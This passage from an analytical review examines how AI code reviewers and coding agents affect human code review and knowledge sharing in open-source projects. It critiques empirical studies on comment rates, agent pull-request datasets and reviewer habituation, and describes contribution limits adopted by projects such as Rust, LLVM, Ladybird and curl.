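| Monthly outcome for each maintainer | Estimated change after adoption |
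|---|---|
| Review comments per pull request | +14% |
| Pull requests reviewed | +10% |
| Repositories maintained | −0.6% |
| Pull requests from human accounts | +8% |
| Pull requests from bot accounts | +5% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | −34% |
| Commits per human pull request | −16% |
| Lines added per bot pull request | +4% |
| Files and commits per bot pull request | No significant change |

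Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer adds to the maintenance burden because maintainers receive more pull requests. But human pull requests also got smaller. If maintainers received 8% more of them, each with 14% fewer added lines, they would have about 7% less new code from people to read. Whether their total work rises or falls depends on how much effort goes into handling each request and how much goes into reading the code.

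The percentages also describe changes in the count plus one, because Xu and colleagues add one to each count before taking its logarithm so that months with a count of zero can stay in the data. For a maintainer who reviews one pull request a month, a 10% increase in the count plus one means going from 2 to 2.2, so the count itself rises by 20%, from 1 to 1.2. The true increase in bot pull requests is probably much larger than 5%, since maintainers handled very few of them in a typical month.

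Human pull requests rose sharply in the first month after adoption, soon returned to their earlier level, and eventually fell below the comparison group's. The average obscures these changes. Bot pull requests rose steadily. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors welcomed the new reviewer at first, then became less inclined to contribute themselves and handed more of the work to automated accounts.

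A simpler explanation for the early peak is that maintainers adopted Copilot when they were busy. Copilot needs a pull request to review, so every adopter had at least one in the month they adopted it. Xu and colleagues exclude the first pull request Copilot reviewed for each maintainer, but a busy month usually contains several. If the month before adoption was already busy, a return to normal could look like a fall below the comparison group. Interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* also suggest that a growing volume of pull requests leads people to adopt AI review. In the paper's survey, respondents who used AI more for reviewing did not report that review was less difficult.

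The explanation about automated accounts is also doubtful, because most of the bots are rule-based. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belong to coding agents, and those 13 opened 1.7% of all pull requests. A bot that updates dependencies opens a pull request when a new version comes out, regardless of who will review it. It seems more likely that maintainers who turned on one automated tool turned on others around the same time.

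Xu and colleagues also ran a check that allows for maintainers switching Copilot's reviewer on and off. They report that it confirms the main results. However, the estimate for human pull requests (0.216) is smaller than its standard error (0.234), so on those figures it is not statistically significant, although their table marks it as significant at the 1% level.

A separate analysis of merge speed covered 643,272 pull requests. At any given moment, a human pull request that Copilot had reviewed was 4.2% more likely to be merged than pull requests without a Copilot review, and the advantage was greater for small changes than for large ones. A bot pull request that Copilot had reviewed was 21.5% less likely to be merged than the same comparison group. Most pull requests in that group come from people, so the 21.5% figure combines any effect of Copilot with the general difference between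 bots' and people's pull requests. A comparison with bot pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed would be more informative.

For knowledge sharing, the most relevant result is the 14% rise in review comments per pull request. This measure's definition does not exclude Copilot's own comments, which could explain the whole increase. The typical pull request had a little over one comment, so the rise amounts to about 0.3 comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot averages between 1.5 and 2.4 comments on the agent-written pull requests it reviews. If it posts about as many on other pull requests, reviewing about one in five would produce the rise even if people commented as much as before.

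### Whether people comment less

Older research on rule-based bots suggests that automated feedback can replace human comments. In *Quality Gatekeepers*, Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) studied 1,194 projects that had adopted a code review bot, usually one that reports how much of the code the tests cover. They used a regression discontinuity design to compare the trend in each outcome during the year before adoption with the trend during the year after. After adoption, projects merged more pull requests each month and rejected fewer, and developers wrote fewer comments. The counts exclude the bots' own comments.

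The developers Wessel and colleagues interviewed said that contributors now fix problems on their own after reading the bot's report. If so, some of the missing comments were probably short requests such as "please add a test", and later readers lose little without them. But a reviewer who asks for a test may also explain what could break without it, and a coverage percentage does not include that explanation.

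The study had no comparison group of projects without a bot. If projects also introduced automated tests or stricter rules around the time they adopted a bot, those changes could have reduced the comments instead. In a pilot study of two projects, comments per pull request rose rather than fell in CakePHP, a web framework, after it began using a coverage bot.

More recent figures are compatible with AI reviewers having a similar effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks human review in open-source repositories for AI research and development. People kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI-written code, but by June 2026 their inline comments per thousand changed lines on these pull requests had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level.

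Human reviewers may be leaving the detailed comments to AI reviewers, but longer changes alone could also lower the comment rate, or reviewers may have become less careful. The figures don't show which repositories use an AI reviewer. It would be useful to compare repositories with and without one, and to find out what kinds of comments have disappeared.

### When AI reviews AI-written code

In some pull requests, a coding agent writes the code and an AI reviewer comments on it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests and found that 248,641 of them (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The number with an AI review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

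The same AI product often wrote and reviewed a pull request. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the AI-reviewed pull requests it had written. An author and a reviewer that share a model may overlook the same mistakes, but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not test this because GitHub does not record which model a product uses. They also had no data on human reviews, so people may also have reviewed some of these pull requests carefully.

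Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's figures for late 2025 are incomplete, which they attribute to a delay in GH Archive. A more likely reason is that pull-request descriptions disappeared from the archive in October. Their method relies on those descriptions to recognize several agents, so the missing pull requests may never appear in the archive.

CodeRabbit puts a heading on many of its comments, such as "potential issue", "refactor suggestion" or "nitpick". None of its headings is for explaining a convention. Another heading is for asking someone to verify a behavior or an assumption, but CodeRabbit used it on less than 1% of its comments on each agent's code.

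In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 agent-written pull requests and to rate each from 1 to 10 on qualities including relevance and clarity. More than half of the comments were not instructions, descriptions or clarifications, and most of these were routine output such as status notices. Clarifications, the type closest to an explanation, made up only 8.6% of comments. They had the highest average rating for relevance (8.15, compared with 6.91 overall) but the lowest for clarity.

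Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve, and the average comment on them was less relevant. Both correlations are weak, with magnitudes of about 0.2. Fatima and colleagues describe the lower relevance as dilution and recommend that bots comment less. The advice is reasonable, but their analysis does not account for the size of the change, and a large change would probably attract more comments and take longer anyway.

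*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the team behind the 300-project comparison, covers a longer period. It analyzed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects up to February 2026. In projects that adopted AI agents quickly or AI reviewers gradually, reviews that an agent started were more efficient than those involving only people. Most combinations of people and AI reviewers also had more "review smells", warning signs such as an empty description or a very large change.

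Both measures partly depend on how projects use AI reviewers. Efficiency is the number of days to a decision per thousand changed lines. A 100-line change that takes one day scores 10, while a 1,000-line change that takes five days scores 5 and so seems twice as efficient. Reviews with agents tended to involve larger changes, which may partly explain why they seem faster.

One smell, "review buddies", occurs when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. The rule counts AI reviewers, so a project that uses one on every pull request will always have this smell. Human reviewers who always work together may develop a narrow view, but the presence of an AI reviewer is not evidence that people have stopped giving their own views.

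### Should people stop reviewing?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that coding agents should take over most code review because they can now serve all its purposes more cheaply than people can. It also argues that requiring people to review AI-written code would create a growing queue, and that tired reviewers would approve changes that merely look right. It therefore proposes that agents approve routine changes, while people handle those that are risky, involve new architecture or require a legally accountable person.

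Monperrus includes knowledge transfer among the purposes agents can serve. They can write explanations on request, summarize the architecture and update the documentation whenever a project merges a change. Monperrus expects this to spread knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's passing remarks. But he acknowledges a real risk that teams will lose the informal conversations through which people pick up unwritten knowledge, and proposes pair programming and structured mentoring as a remedy.

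A month later, Tufano argued that review is a conversation, and that the knowledge it produces is part of its long-term value. Tufano attributed the narrowness of AI reviewers' comments partly to how researchers prepare training data. Researchers often keep only comments that led to a clear edit of particular lines, and discard those that led to a discussion or an explanation. The training data therefore contains few of the exchanges people learn most from.

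Tufano describes a better AI reviewer and does not propose removing AI from review. This reviewer would ask questions, request evidence, explain conventions, compare alternatives and summarize what people have agreed. It would also refer some decisions to a maintainer and stay silent when it had nothing useful to add. Researchers would judge it by results, such as whether the thread records the reasons for a decision, instead of by how closely its comments resemble human ones.

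The evidence on finding defects gives Monperrus some support. In projects that use AI reviewers heavily, they already supply about as many accepted edits as people do, and Zhong and colleagues' data end before the latest models were released. The many incorrect suggestions in their sample are a good reason not to let the AI reviewers of 2025 approve changes alone, but such suggestions may become less common as models improve.

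The evidence on knowledge transfer is much less favorable. Monperrus's claim is about what agents could write, but in practice AI reviewers have hardly ever explained a project's conventions. This could change if projects asked for it. A tidy summary attached to each merged change might well serve later readers better than a long thread, and an agent would write one every time. However, an agent can summarize only the reasons it has access to. In the spreadsheet example, the contributor knew that archives mix old and new dates, and wrote this down only because a reviewer asked.

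The proposed remedy, pair programming, also fits companies better than open source. Volunteers on different continents can rarely program in pairs, and when they do, nobody else can read what they said. Monperrus lists team awareness as a fourth purpose of review but gives no separate argument that agents can provide it.

The numbers partly support Tufano's description of human review. Human reviewers often ask about the code author's intentions, but only about half of their conversations on human-written code continue past the first comment, so much human review is also one-shot commenting. Tufano's paper is a proposal and does not test a more conversational AI reviewer, so there is no evidence yet that one would do better.

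It is easy to make an AI reviewer ask more questions, but a person might ask different ones. In *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh ran several older models on code from Gerrit, an open-source review tool. Two general-purpose language models asked questions in 65% and 48% of their comments, compared with 40% for the project's human reviewers. The human reviewers used 63% of their questions to make suggestions, such as "could you reuse the existing function here?", while the models used 57–84% of theirs, depending on the model, to request more context.

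Kazemi and colleagues treat this difference as a reason to give AI-written questions less prominence, since a reviewer who has to ask for context is less help to the author. But a naive question can help later readers if it leads the author to write down something that only the author knows. Whether this happens depends on whether contributors will bother to answer a machine in public. In Zhong and colleagues' 300 projects, at most 15% of the conversations that AI reviewers started went beyond the first comment, but few of those first comments contained questions.

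## Human feedback on pull requests written by AI agents

A reviewer's comments on a pull request written by a person teach at least one developer, who may use the lesson again, but the same comments on a coding agent's pull request may improve the code without teaching anybody.

Suppose the user in the spreadsheet example had asked an agent to fix the crash. The reviewer explains that the project's functions never drop data without logging a warning, and the agent adds one. The agent won't remember the rule on its next task unless someone saves it where the agent will read it. The user may learn the rule, but only by reading the thread, and may not know the code well enough to follow the explanation. A stranger who finds the thread three years later benefits as much as they would have if no agent had been involved.

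The reviewer may also learn less. An agent can always produce a reason for its code, but it would not mention the archives, as the contributor did, unless the user had told it about them. According to Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners often complain that no person formed the intention behind an agent's code, so there is nobody to ask about it.

A reviewer who teaches a newcomer benefits partly because the newcomer's next pull request needs less work. That benefit shrinks if the newcomer only passes the comments to an agent, so the reviewer also has less selfish reason to explain anything. The explanation is still just as valuable to later readers.

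### How many there are, and how researchers find them

Treude and Baltes cite GitHub's figure of more than 17 million agent pull requests a month, which dates from March 2026, according to the podcast AI & I. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by September the monthly count was 110 million and agents' share of all pull requests had risen from 17% to over 40%.

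Those figures cover GitHub as a whole, and the share in open source seems to be lower. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that, across a million open-source repositories, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. That figure excludes agents that leave no co-author line.

Much of the research on how people respond to agents uses one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories. For 33,596 of these pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, it also includes comments, reviews and commits. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels that agent platforms add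 to pull requests, and traces in the commits.

AIDev is already out of date. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives the dataset's end date as August 1, 2025, and by September 2026 agents were opening as many pull requests about every six hours as the whole dataset contains. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the starred subset, so an average over that subset largely describes how people used Codex in the summer of 2025.

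### How often people review agents' code

About 84% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's starred subset have no recorded human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% had no recorded review at all and another 23% had been reviewed only by AI tools.

Much of this apparent collapse in human review reflects which repositories the pull requests come from. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories, after removing 1,044 written by bots or agents from the human sample.

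| In the same repositories | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a recorded comment from a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that give an agent orders | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Human comments classed as review | 4,164 | 4,128 |
| The same, per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |

People took part about equally often, but they wrote roughly 40% fewer review comments on each agent pull request. Many of their other comments were commands such as "fix the failing test", from which a reader learns very little. Such commands may partly explain why Zhong and colleagues found that conversations about AI-written code run 11.8% longer. Even the comments classed as review include "thanks" and "looks good", and the comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

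Duma and colleagues also seem to have missed many comments by counting only general ones. Their total for the starred subset, 39,122, matches the number of general comments that Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found there in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, and AIDev stores inline comments and review summaries separately. Using all three kinds and excluding bots, Watanabe and colleagues found feedback on 7,408 agent pull requests, or 22% of the subset, compared with the 16% that Duma and colleagues report. Neither figure includes pull requests that people read and merged without writing anything.

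Human review of agents' code has since become more common. Agarwal and colleagues downloaded projects' full histories and found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen toward 14%, about the same as the share for people's pull requests. Early users may have trusted agents' work at first and later become more cautious, or agents may have spread to projects with stricter rules.

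More review does not always mean that one person is teaching another. In the same data, the developer who started the agent was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. A developer who corrects their own agent may write something useful to later readers, but no second developer learns from the exchange. AI reviewers are also writing more of the feedback. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review had overtaken human review in repositories that adopted agents.

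### What the comments are about

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) analyzed 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 agent pull requests from AIDev to find out what reviewers raise. They used software to group the comments by vocabulary, then merged the groups into 12 themes with help from GPT-5. A smaller language model assigned each comment to a theme and agreed with a human labeler on 79% of 571 comments (kappa = 0.73).

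| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Features, logic and correctness | 38.5% |
| Simplifying or restructuring code | 14% |
| Documentation and logs | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing changes | 10% |
| Tests | Just over 5% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security | 2.9% |
| Build and configuration | 2.5% |
| Performance | About 1% |
| Automated build and release workflows | 0.6% |
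| Command-line tools | Very few |

A tenth of the comments ask for something to be undone, which suggests that agents often change things nobody wanted changed. Documentation came up in 13.0% of comments on accepted pull requests and 10.1% of those on rejected ones, while tests came up in 5.4% and 6.5%. Haider and Zimmermann infer that reviewers polish the documentation once they think the logic is sound. This is plausible, but they compared many themes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

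They describe no step that removes comments by AI reviewers, so the table probably mixes comments from people and tools. The share from tools could be large. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) kept only 2,735 of 9,403 inline comments on accepted agent pull requests after removing bot comments, comments in other languages and trivial remarks.

The themes also classify comments by topic, so a reviewer who explains a naming convention and one who writes "rename this" both count under style. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* comes closer to measuring knowledge of the project by counting comments that name existing code outside the change. One such comment read, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was in a file that the agent had not touched. About 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests named code outside the change. When the researchers looked up the same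 names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1–1.4% of comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the 6.5%.

Anyone who reads a comment like that learns that a helper function exists, which is useful, but not why the project prefers it.

### Quick merges and abandoned work

The five agents write differently. Watanabe and colleagues found that Codex organizes its descriptions with headings and lists, Copilot includes a lot of code, and Cursor is unusually polite. People also respond to the agents differently. The comments per pull request below are Watanabe and colleagues' count of human comments divided by the number of pull requests for each agent. The last column is from *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which studied 33,707 pull requests from a version of the same dataset.

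| Agent | Human comments per pull request | Merged | Median time to a decision | Merged within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.2 | 82.6% | About 1 minute | 42.9% |
| Cursor | 0.8 | 65.2% | 54 minutes | Not given |
| Devin | 1.4 | 53.8% | 9 hours | 1.0% |
| Claude Code | 2.0 | 59.0% | 2 hours | 2.9% |
| Copilot | 3.3 | 43.0% | 13 hours | 0.1% |

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that structured descriptions may help reviewers decide faster, but warn that simpler changes could produce the same pattern. The first explanation is unlikely for Codex. Half of its pull requests are settled in about a minute, which gives hardly anyone time to read the description and then judge the code. More likely, the person who started Codex had already looked at the result and opened the pull request only to merge it. Copilot's pull requests get many comments because developers tend to give it instructions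 in public comments.

Dao and colleagues found that projects merged 28.3% of all agents' pull requests within a minute, and Codex wrote almost all of these. They were smaller than the rest (a median of 68 changed lines, against 104) and modified important configuration files less often. They contain almost no public feedback, even if the developer evaluated the code beforehand.

Dao and colleagues contrast these easy merges with "ghosting", in which a pull request receives human feedback, gets no new commit for more than 14 days and is rejected. Of 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, 3.8% were ghosted, or about 90. The rate was 10.0% for Codex and 0.9% for Devin. They write that agents frequently fail in this way when they face subjective feedback, which is a much stronger claim than their numbers support.

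They also did not sort feedback into subjective and objective, and based their claim about subjective feedback on reading cases that their prediction model had missed. They have no comparable figure for human contributors, who also abandon pull requests. Their definition of abandonment excludes pull requests that are still open but forgotten, so the true abandonment rate is probably higher than 3.8%.

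The word "ghosting" is a little misleading. An agent typically returns to a pull request because a person tells it to, so an abandoned pull request usually means that the person lost interest. Either way, the reviewer has written an explanation that neither improved the code nor reached the contributor.

To spare maintainers this, Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict which pull requests will attract the most reviews and comments, using only information available when a pull request is opened. On later pull requests, the model scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though the size of the change alone scored 0.93. In repositories outside the training data, the model scored 0.83 and size alone scored 0.65. The researchers recommend that projects flag large changes and quickly reject those without a plan. This could prevent a lot of wasted effort, but it treats every comment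 as a burden, and people are most likely to explain something in the pull requests with the most discussion.

### Human attention since 2024

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that human comments per changed line fell more steeply on pull requests with traces of AI than on others. By June 2026 the rate on pull requests with such traces was 36% of the early-2024 level, compared with 46% on the others. The data cover 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI.

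Longer changes alone can lower such rates, so the table below also uses the monthly totals to calculate comments per pull request, for merged pull requests that a person other than the author reviewed.

| | Lines changed per pull request | Human comments per 1,000 lines | Human comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024, no AI detected | 366 | 4.0 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
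| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.4 | 1.11 |

Comments per pull request fell by about 24%, less than half the fall in comments per line. The rest of the per-line decline comes from longer changes. Reviewers wrote the same number of comments on pull requests with and without detected AI use, and the AI-assisted ones had fewer comments per line because they were longer.

A contributor hoping to learn from a review has therefore lost about a quarter of the comments, not half. The total number of human comments roughly doubled, from about 18,000 to 37,000 a month, but the data include many more active repositories in 2026 than in 2024.

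The share of merged pull requests that people review at all also depends on how it is calculated. Across all merged pull requests in June 2026, people reviewed 79% of those without detected AI use and 71% of those with it. When repositories are weighted by their number of core contributors, both figures are 78%. A few repositories with many AI-assisted pull requests and little review must account for most of the gap.

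Human review has become rare for "fleet operators", the analysis's term for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Newer repositories explain much of the drop, since the June figure was 44% in repositories that were active throughout. The analysis did not measure how much of the fleet operators' code AI wrote. But these accounts made up 15% of merged pull requests by spring 2026, so a good deal of code is entering these projects without public discussion between people.

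Some pull requests in the group without detected AI use certainly contain AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Whether reviewers get used to agents

Reviewers might pay less attention after approving many agent pull requests without trouble. Yu and colleagues found a possible sign of this, a rise in approvals, in 11,429 AIDev reviews from January to July 2025. Only 52% of reviewers approved more often in the later half of their reviews, while 28% approved less often and 20% equally often. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43% in the last.

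Their null results on wording are more relevant to knowledge sharing. The average comment had 17.6 words in the earliest tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the latest tenth. The share of comments with a question, a block of code or a verb such as "rename" went from 73% to 71%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Restricting the analysis to comments of at least 15 words did not change these results.

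Rubber-stamping would probably make comments shorter and vaguer, so these results are some evidence against it. But half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a decline. The measures also cover only the comments that people wrote, so they would show no change if a reviewer went from leaving three careful comments to leaving one equally careful comment.

Approvals may also have risen because agents improved during those seven months or because people learned which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which suggests that reviewers changed, but the two effects are hard to separate because each person's experience grows over time. Approvals of human pull requests showed no trend over the same period, so a general decline in review standards is unlikely. Yu and colleagues acknowledge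 that they cannot rule out that the code improved, and that the cleanest test would be to check for defects after the merge.

This finding is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that projects increasingly review agents' code, although they present the two as opposites. A project can start requiring a review of every agent pull request while its individual reviewers become more willing to approve.

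### What reviewers say about the cost

Repository data cannot show why a reviewer chooses to explain something or not. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries about reviewing AI-written pull requests. Respondents generally did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason for rejection, but they wanted a limited scope, a rationale based on the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who responds, and someone to maintain the code after it is merged.

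Rahman and colleagues call the work that falls on reviewers when these things are missing "reviewability debt". Respondents also said they mentored differently when they could not see a person behind the contribution. With newcomers who used AI, they cared more about visible participation in the current review than about the contributor's profile. One maintainer quoted in GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* asked how much time to spend on "something that you didn't spend any time on".

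These answers fit the idea that reviewers explain less when they expect nobody to learn from the explanation. But the answers are self-reports and reactions to scenarios, and people may be more generous or more impatient in practice than they say.

Agarwal and colleagues used a much larger and looser set of opinions, collecting 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. They sampled 3,100 of the relevant ones and used language models to attach short labels to passages. They then used these labels to build a causal theory by hand, with 26 concepts and 67 relationships between them.

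In this theory, agents produce more code than people can review carefully, and hurried review passes on less knowledge. Developers then understand the code less well, which makes their later reviews worse and leaves them with less to teach. Automated review weakens knowledge transfer further by replacing exchanges between senior and junior developers. AI could instead help people review by handling routine checks and explaining unfamiliar code.

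The theory describes what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that they have not tested it. People who post about code review are more opinionated than those who don't, some are selling review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts. Some posts may also repeat research findings. One passage that Agarwal and colleagues cite, about AI reviewers rarely offering knowledge-transfer suggestions, closely resembles Zhong and colleagues' result, so it would be a mistake to count it as independent support.

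The theory is still useful for deciding what to measure. For example, it predicts that explanations will become less common after review load rises within the same project. Researchers could check this with labeled comments.

### Turning feedback into instructions

A project can preserve feedback given to an agent by adding it to an instruction file that agents read before they start work. GitHub reports that maintainers are converging on shared standards for these files, such as agents.md. In the spreadsheet example, the reviewer could add a line saying that functions must log a warning before they drop data. Every agent that reads the file would then see the rule, as would any newcomer who opened it.

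This could be better than the old arrangement in some ways. A reviewer may explain a convention to 20 contributors in 20 threads, and a later reader would need luck to find any of them. Maintainers have always been able to put such rules in a contributing guide, but many put it off because people often don't read the guide. When an agent reads it every time, maintainers have a selfish reason to write the rule down, since it saves them from repeating the correction. In terms of the public-good problem, *r* goes up, and human readers also benefit.

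Only some of this knowledge could move into such files, however. A rule about warnings fits in a line, but the contributor's remark about archives explains one decision in one function and would be clutter in a file that agents read for every task. Comments that point to existing code could be partly covered. The 6.5% in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* amounts to about 6,000 comments, or three per repository, so a project could easily list the helper functions that agents keep overlooking, but not every function that an agent might need.

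Rule files also tend to leave out the reasons for the rules. "Always log a warning" is enough for an agent, but a newcomer who doesn't know the reason may apply the rule where it makes no sense or be unable to argue that it is out of date. Linking each rule to the thread where it arose would mostly fix this, as long as the thread exists and is public.

GitHub's report is evidence that maintainers are adopting instruction files, but not that review feedback ends up in them or that newcomers read them. Both would be fairly easy to study. Instruction files have a public edit history, so researchers could count how many edits follow a review comment on the same point and check whether reviewers then stop making that comment. Finding out whether people learn from the files would take a survey or an experiment, since reading a file on GitHub leaves no public trace.

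## Closed contribution channels and reviews outside the public record

People outside a project can learn from its code reviews only if outsiders can propose changes and reviewers discuss them in public. Since 2025, some projects have restricted who may open a pull request, and some developers have started reviewing code in conversations with AI agents.

### Effort as a filter

Open-source projects could accept patches from anyone partly because a plausible patch took work to write. Someone who spent a weekend finding out how a library stores dates probably needed the fix and could answer questions about it. This unplanned filter helped keep contributions to a number that reviewers had time for.

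AI tools have reduced the work of contributing far more than the work of reviewing. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that monthly merges across the site rose from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million by mid-2026. A person still takes about as long to review a pull request as before. The merge totals exclude the rejected pull requests that maintainers complain about most.

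Reviewing every newcomer's patch can become unworkable as a way to find regular contributors, even if AI also brings in more good ones. Suppose 20 strangers a month each send a project one patch, a reviewer spends an hour on each patch, and five of the strangers become regulars. The project spends four hours of review per new regular. If AI raises the numbers to 100 patches and 10 new regulars, the project gains more people, but it now spends 10 hours per new regular and 100 hours a month in total, which is more than any volunteer has. The project then has to turn some people away before it knows which of them would have stayed.

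### What projects now ask of outsiders

Ghostty, a terminal emulator, tries to restore the filter by asking for an explanation before any code. First-time contributors open a public "Vouch Request" describing what they want to change and why. Treude and Baltes report that the project automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. Contributors may use AI, including to ask an agent questions about the code, but they must be able to explain their changes without it.

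The Rust programming language's policy on AI-assisted contributions covers one repository, rust-lang/rust, which had 1,281 open pull requests by the project's own count. Five Rust teams adopted the policy. Nelson (2026), who originally wrote it, stresses in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that it is not an official position on language models. Contributors must disclose AI-written code, test it well and keep it to noncritical changes. According to It's FOSS, they must also arrange the contribution with a reviewer in advance, and both must understand the code. Reviewers may, without discussion, close anything that breaks the rules. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* gives protecting "our shared social and technical understanding of the project" as a reason for these limits, and concedes that many of the clauses are unenforceable.

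LLVM adopted its policy after a rise in AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors must read AI-written code themselves before requesting a review, and LLVM expects them to be able to answer questions about it. Two other rules protect teaching more directly. LLVM forbids using AI to fix issues labeled "good first issue", which it sets aside for newcomers to learn from. It also bans AI reviewers from posting comments that no person has checked.

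The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to changes made with AI tools. Such a tag takes an honest contributor almost no effort to add. It is part of the commit message, so it stays with the code even if a project leaves GitHub.

Ladybird, a web browser project, has restricted outside contributions the most. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) announced that only maintainers may introduce code, and that the project would close every open public pull request and not accept patches by email or through issues. Kling argues that a substantial patch is no longer evidence of good faith, which matters for a browser because attackers have patiently earned maintainers' trust in other projects. Outsiders can still report bugs, discuss design and give technical feedback in public, but nobody will review their code. Kling acknowledges that many of the maintainers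 started out by sending patches to projects they cared about.

OpenAI's Codex project also refuses outside code, but for a different reason. Treude and Baltes quote its explanation that implementation "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". If so, outside code is worth little to the project, though bug reports from outsiders may still be valuable.

Few projects seem to close their contribution channels completely. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

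### GitHub's switches and caps

Projects once had to enforce such limits by hand or write their own bots. In February 2026, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* announced two settings that do this. Restricting new pull requests to collaborators, meaning people with write access, leaves earlier ones visible and open to comments. Turning pull requests off also hides the existing ones, so in the spreadsheet example, the stranger who searches for the warning three years later would find nothing. GitHub's *Disabling pull requests* explains that the threads return if the project turns the feature back on.

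In June, GitHub introduced a milder control that lets a project cap how many pull requests each user without write access can have open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that a person opens through an agent count toward that person's limit. By August, organizations could apply one cap to all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

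Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reports that projects can also let only people with write access create issues. This may harm knowledge sharing more than a cap on pull requests, because issues also come from people who have no code to offer. The user whose spreadsheet crashed had only a question and a file, and the maintainer explained the date format in reply.

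### What happened at curl

The recent history of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, shows how hard it is to predict the effects of a restriction. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that the program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. Poor AI-written reports became so frequent in 2025 that curl ended the payments on January 31, 2026.

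Within three months the bad reports had gone, but the number of reports had doubled. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of them now identified real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI, and that many of the others described genuine bugs. The improvement followed the end of the payments, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't show that ending them caused it. Stenberg, posting as bagder, told a reader that the tools had changed and that curl had done nothing differently. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and Git, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which supports that explanation. Ending the rewards may still have put off the worst reporters.

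Accurate vulnerability reports also exhausted curl's maintainers. Stenberg explains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that most reports are accurate, so the project cannot responsibly ignore them. curl therefore stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), the maintainers spent some of that time reviewing waiting pull requests and filling gaps in the documentation. This is more direct evidence than the Italian ban provides that freeing developers from other work can lead to more feedback. But it is one project's own account, and the maintainers also took time off, so open issues and pull requests piled up for a while.

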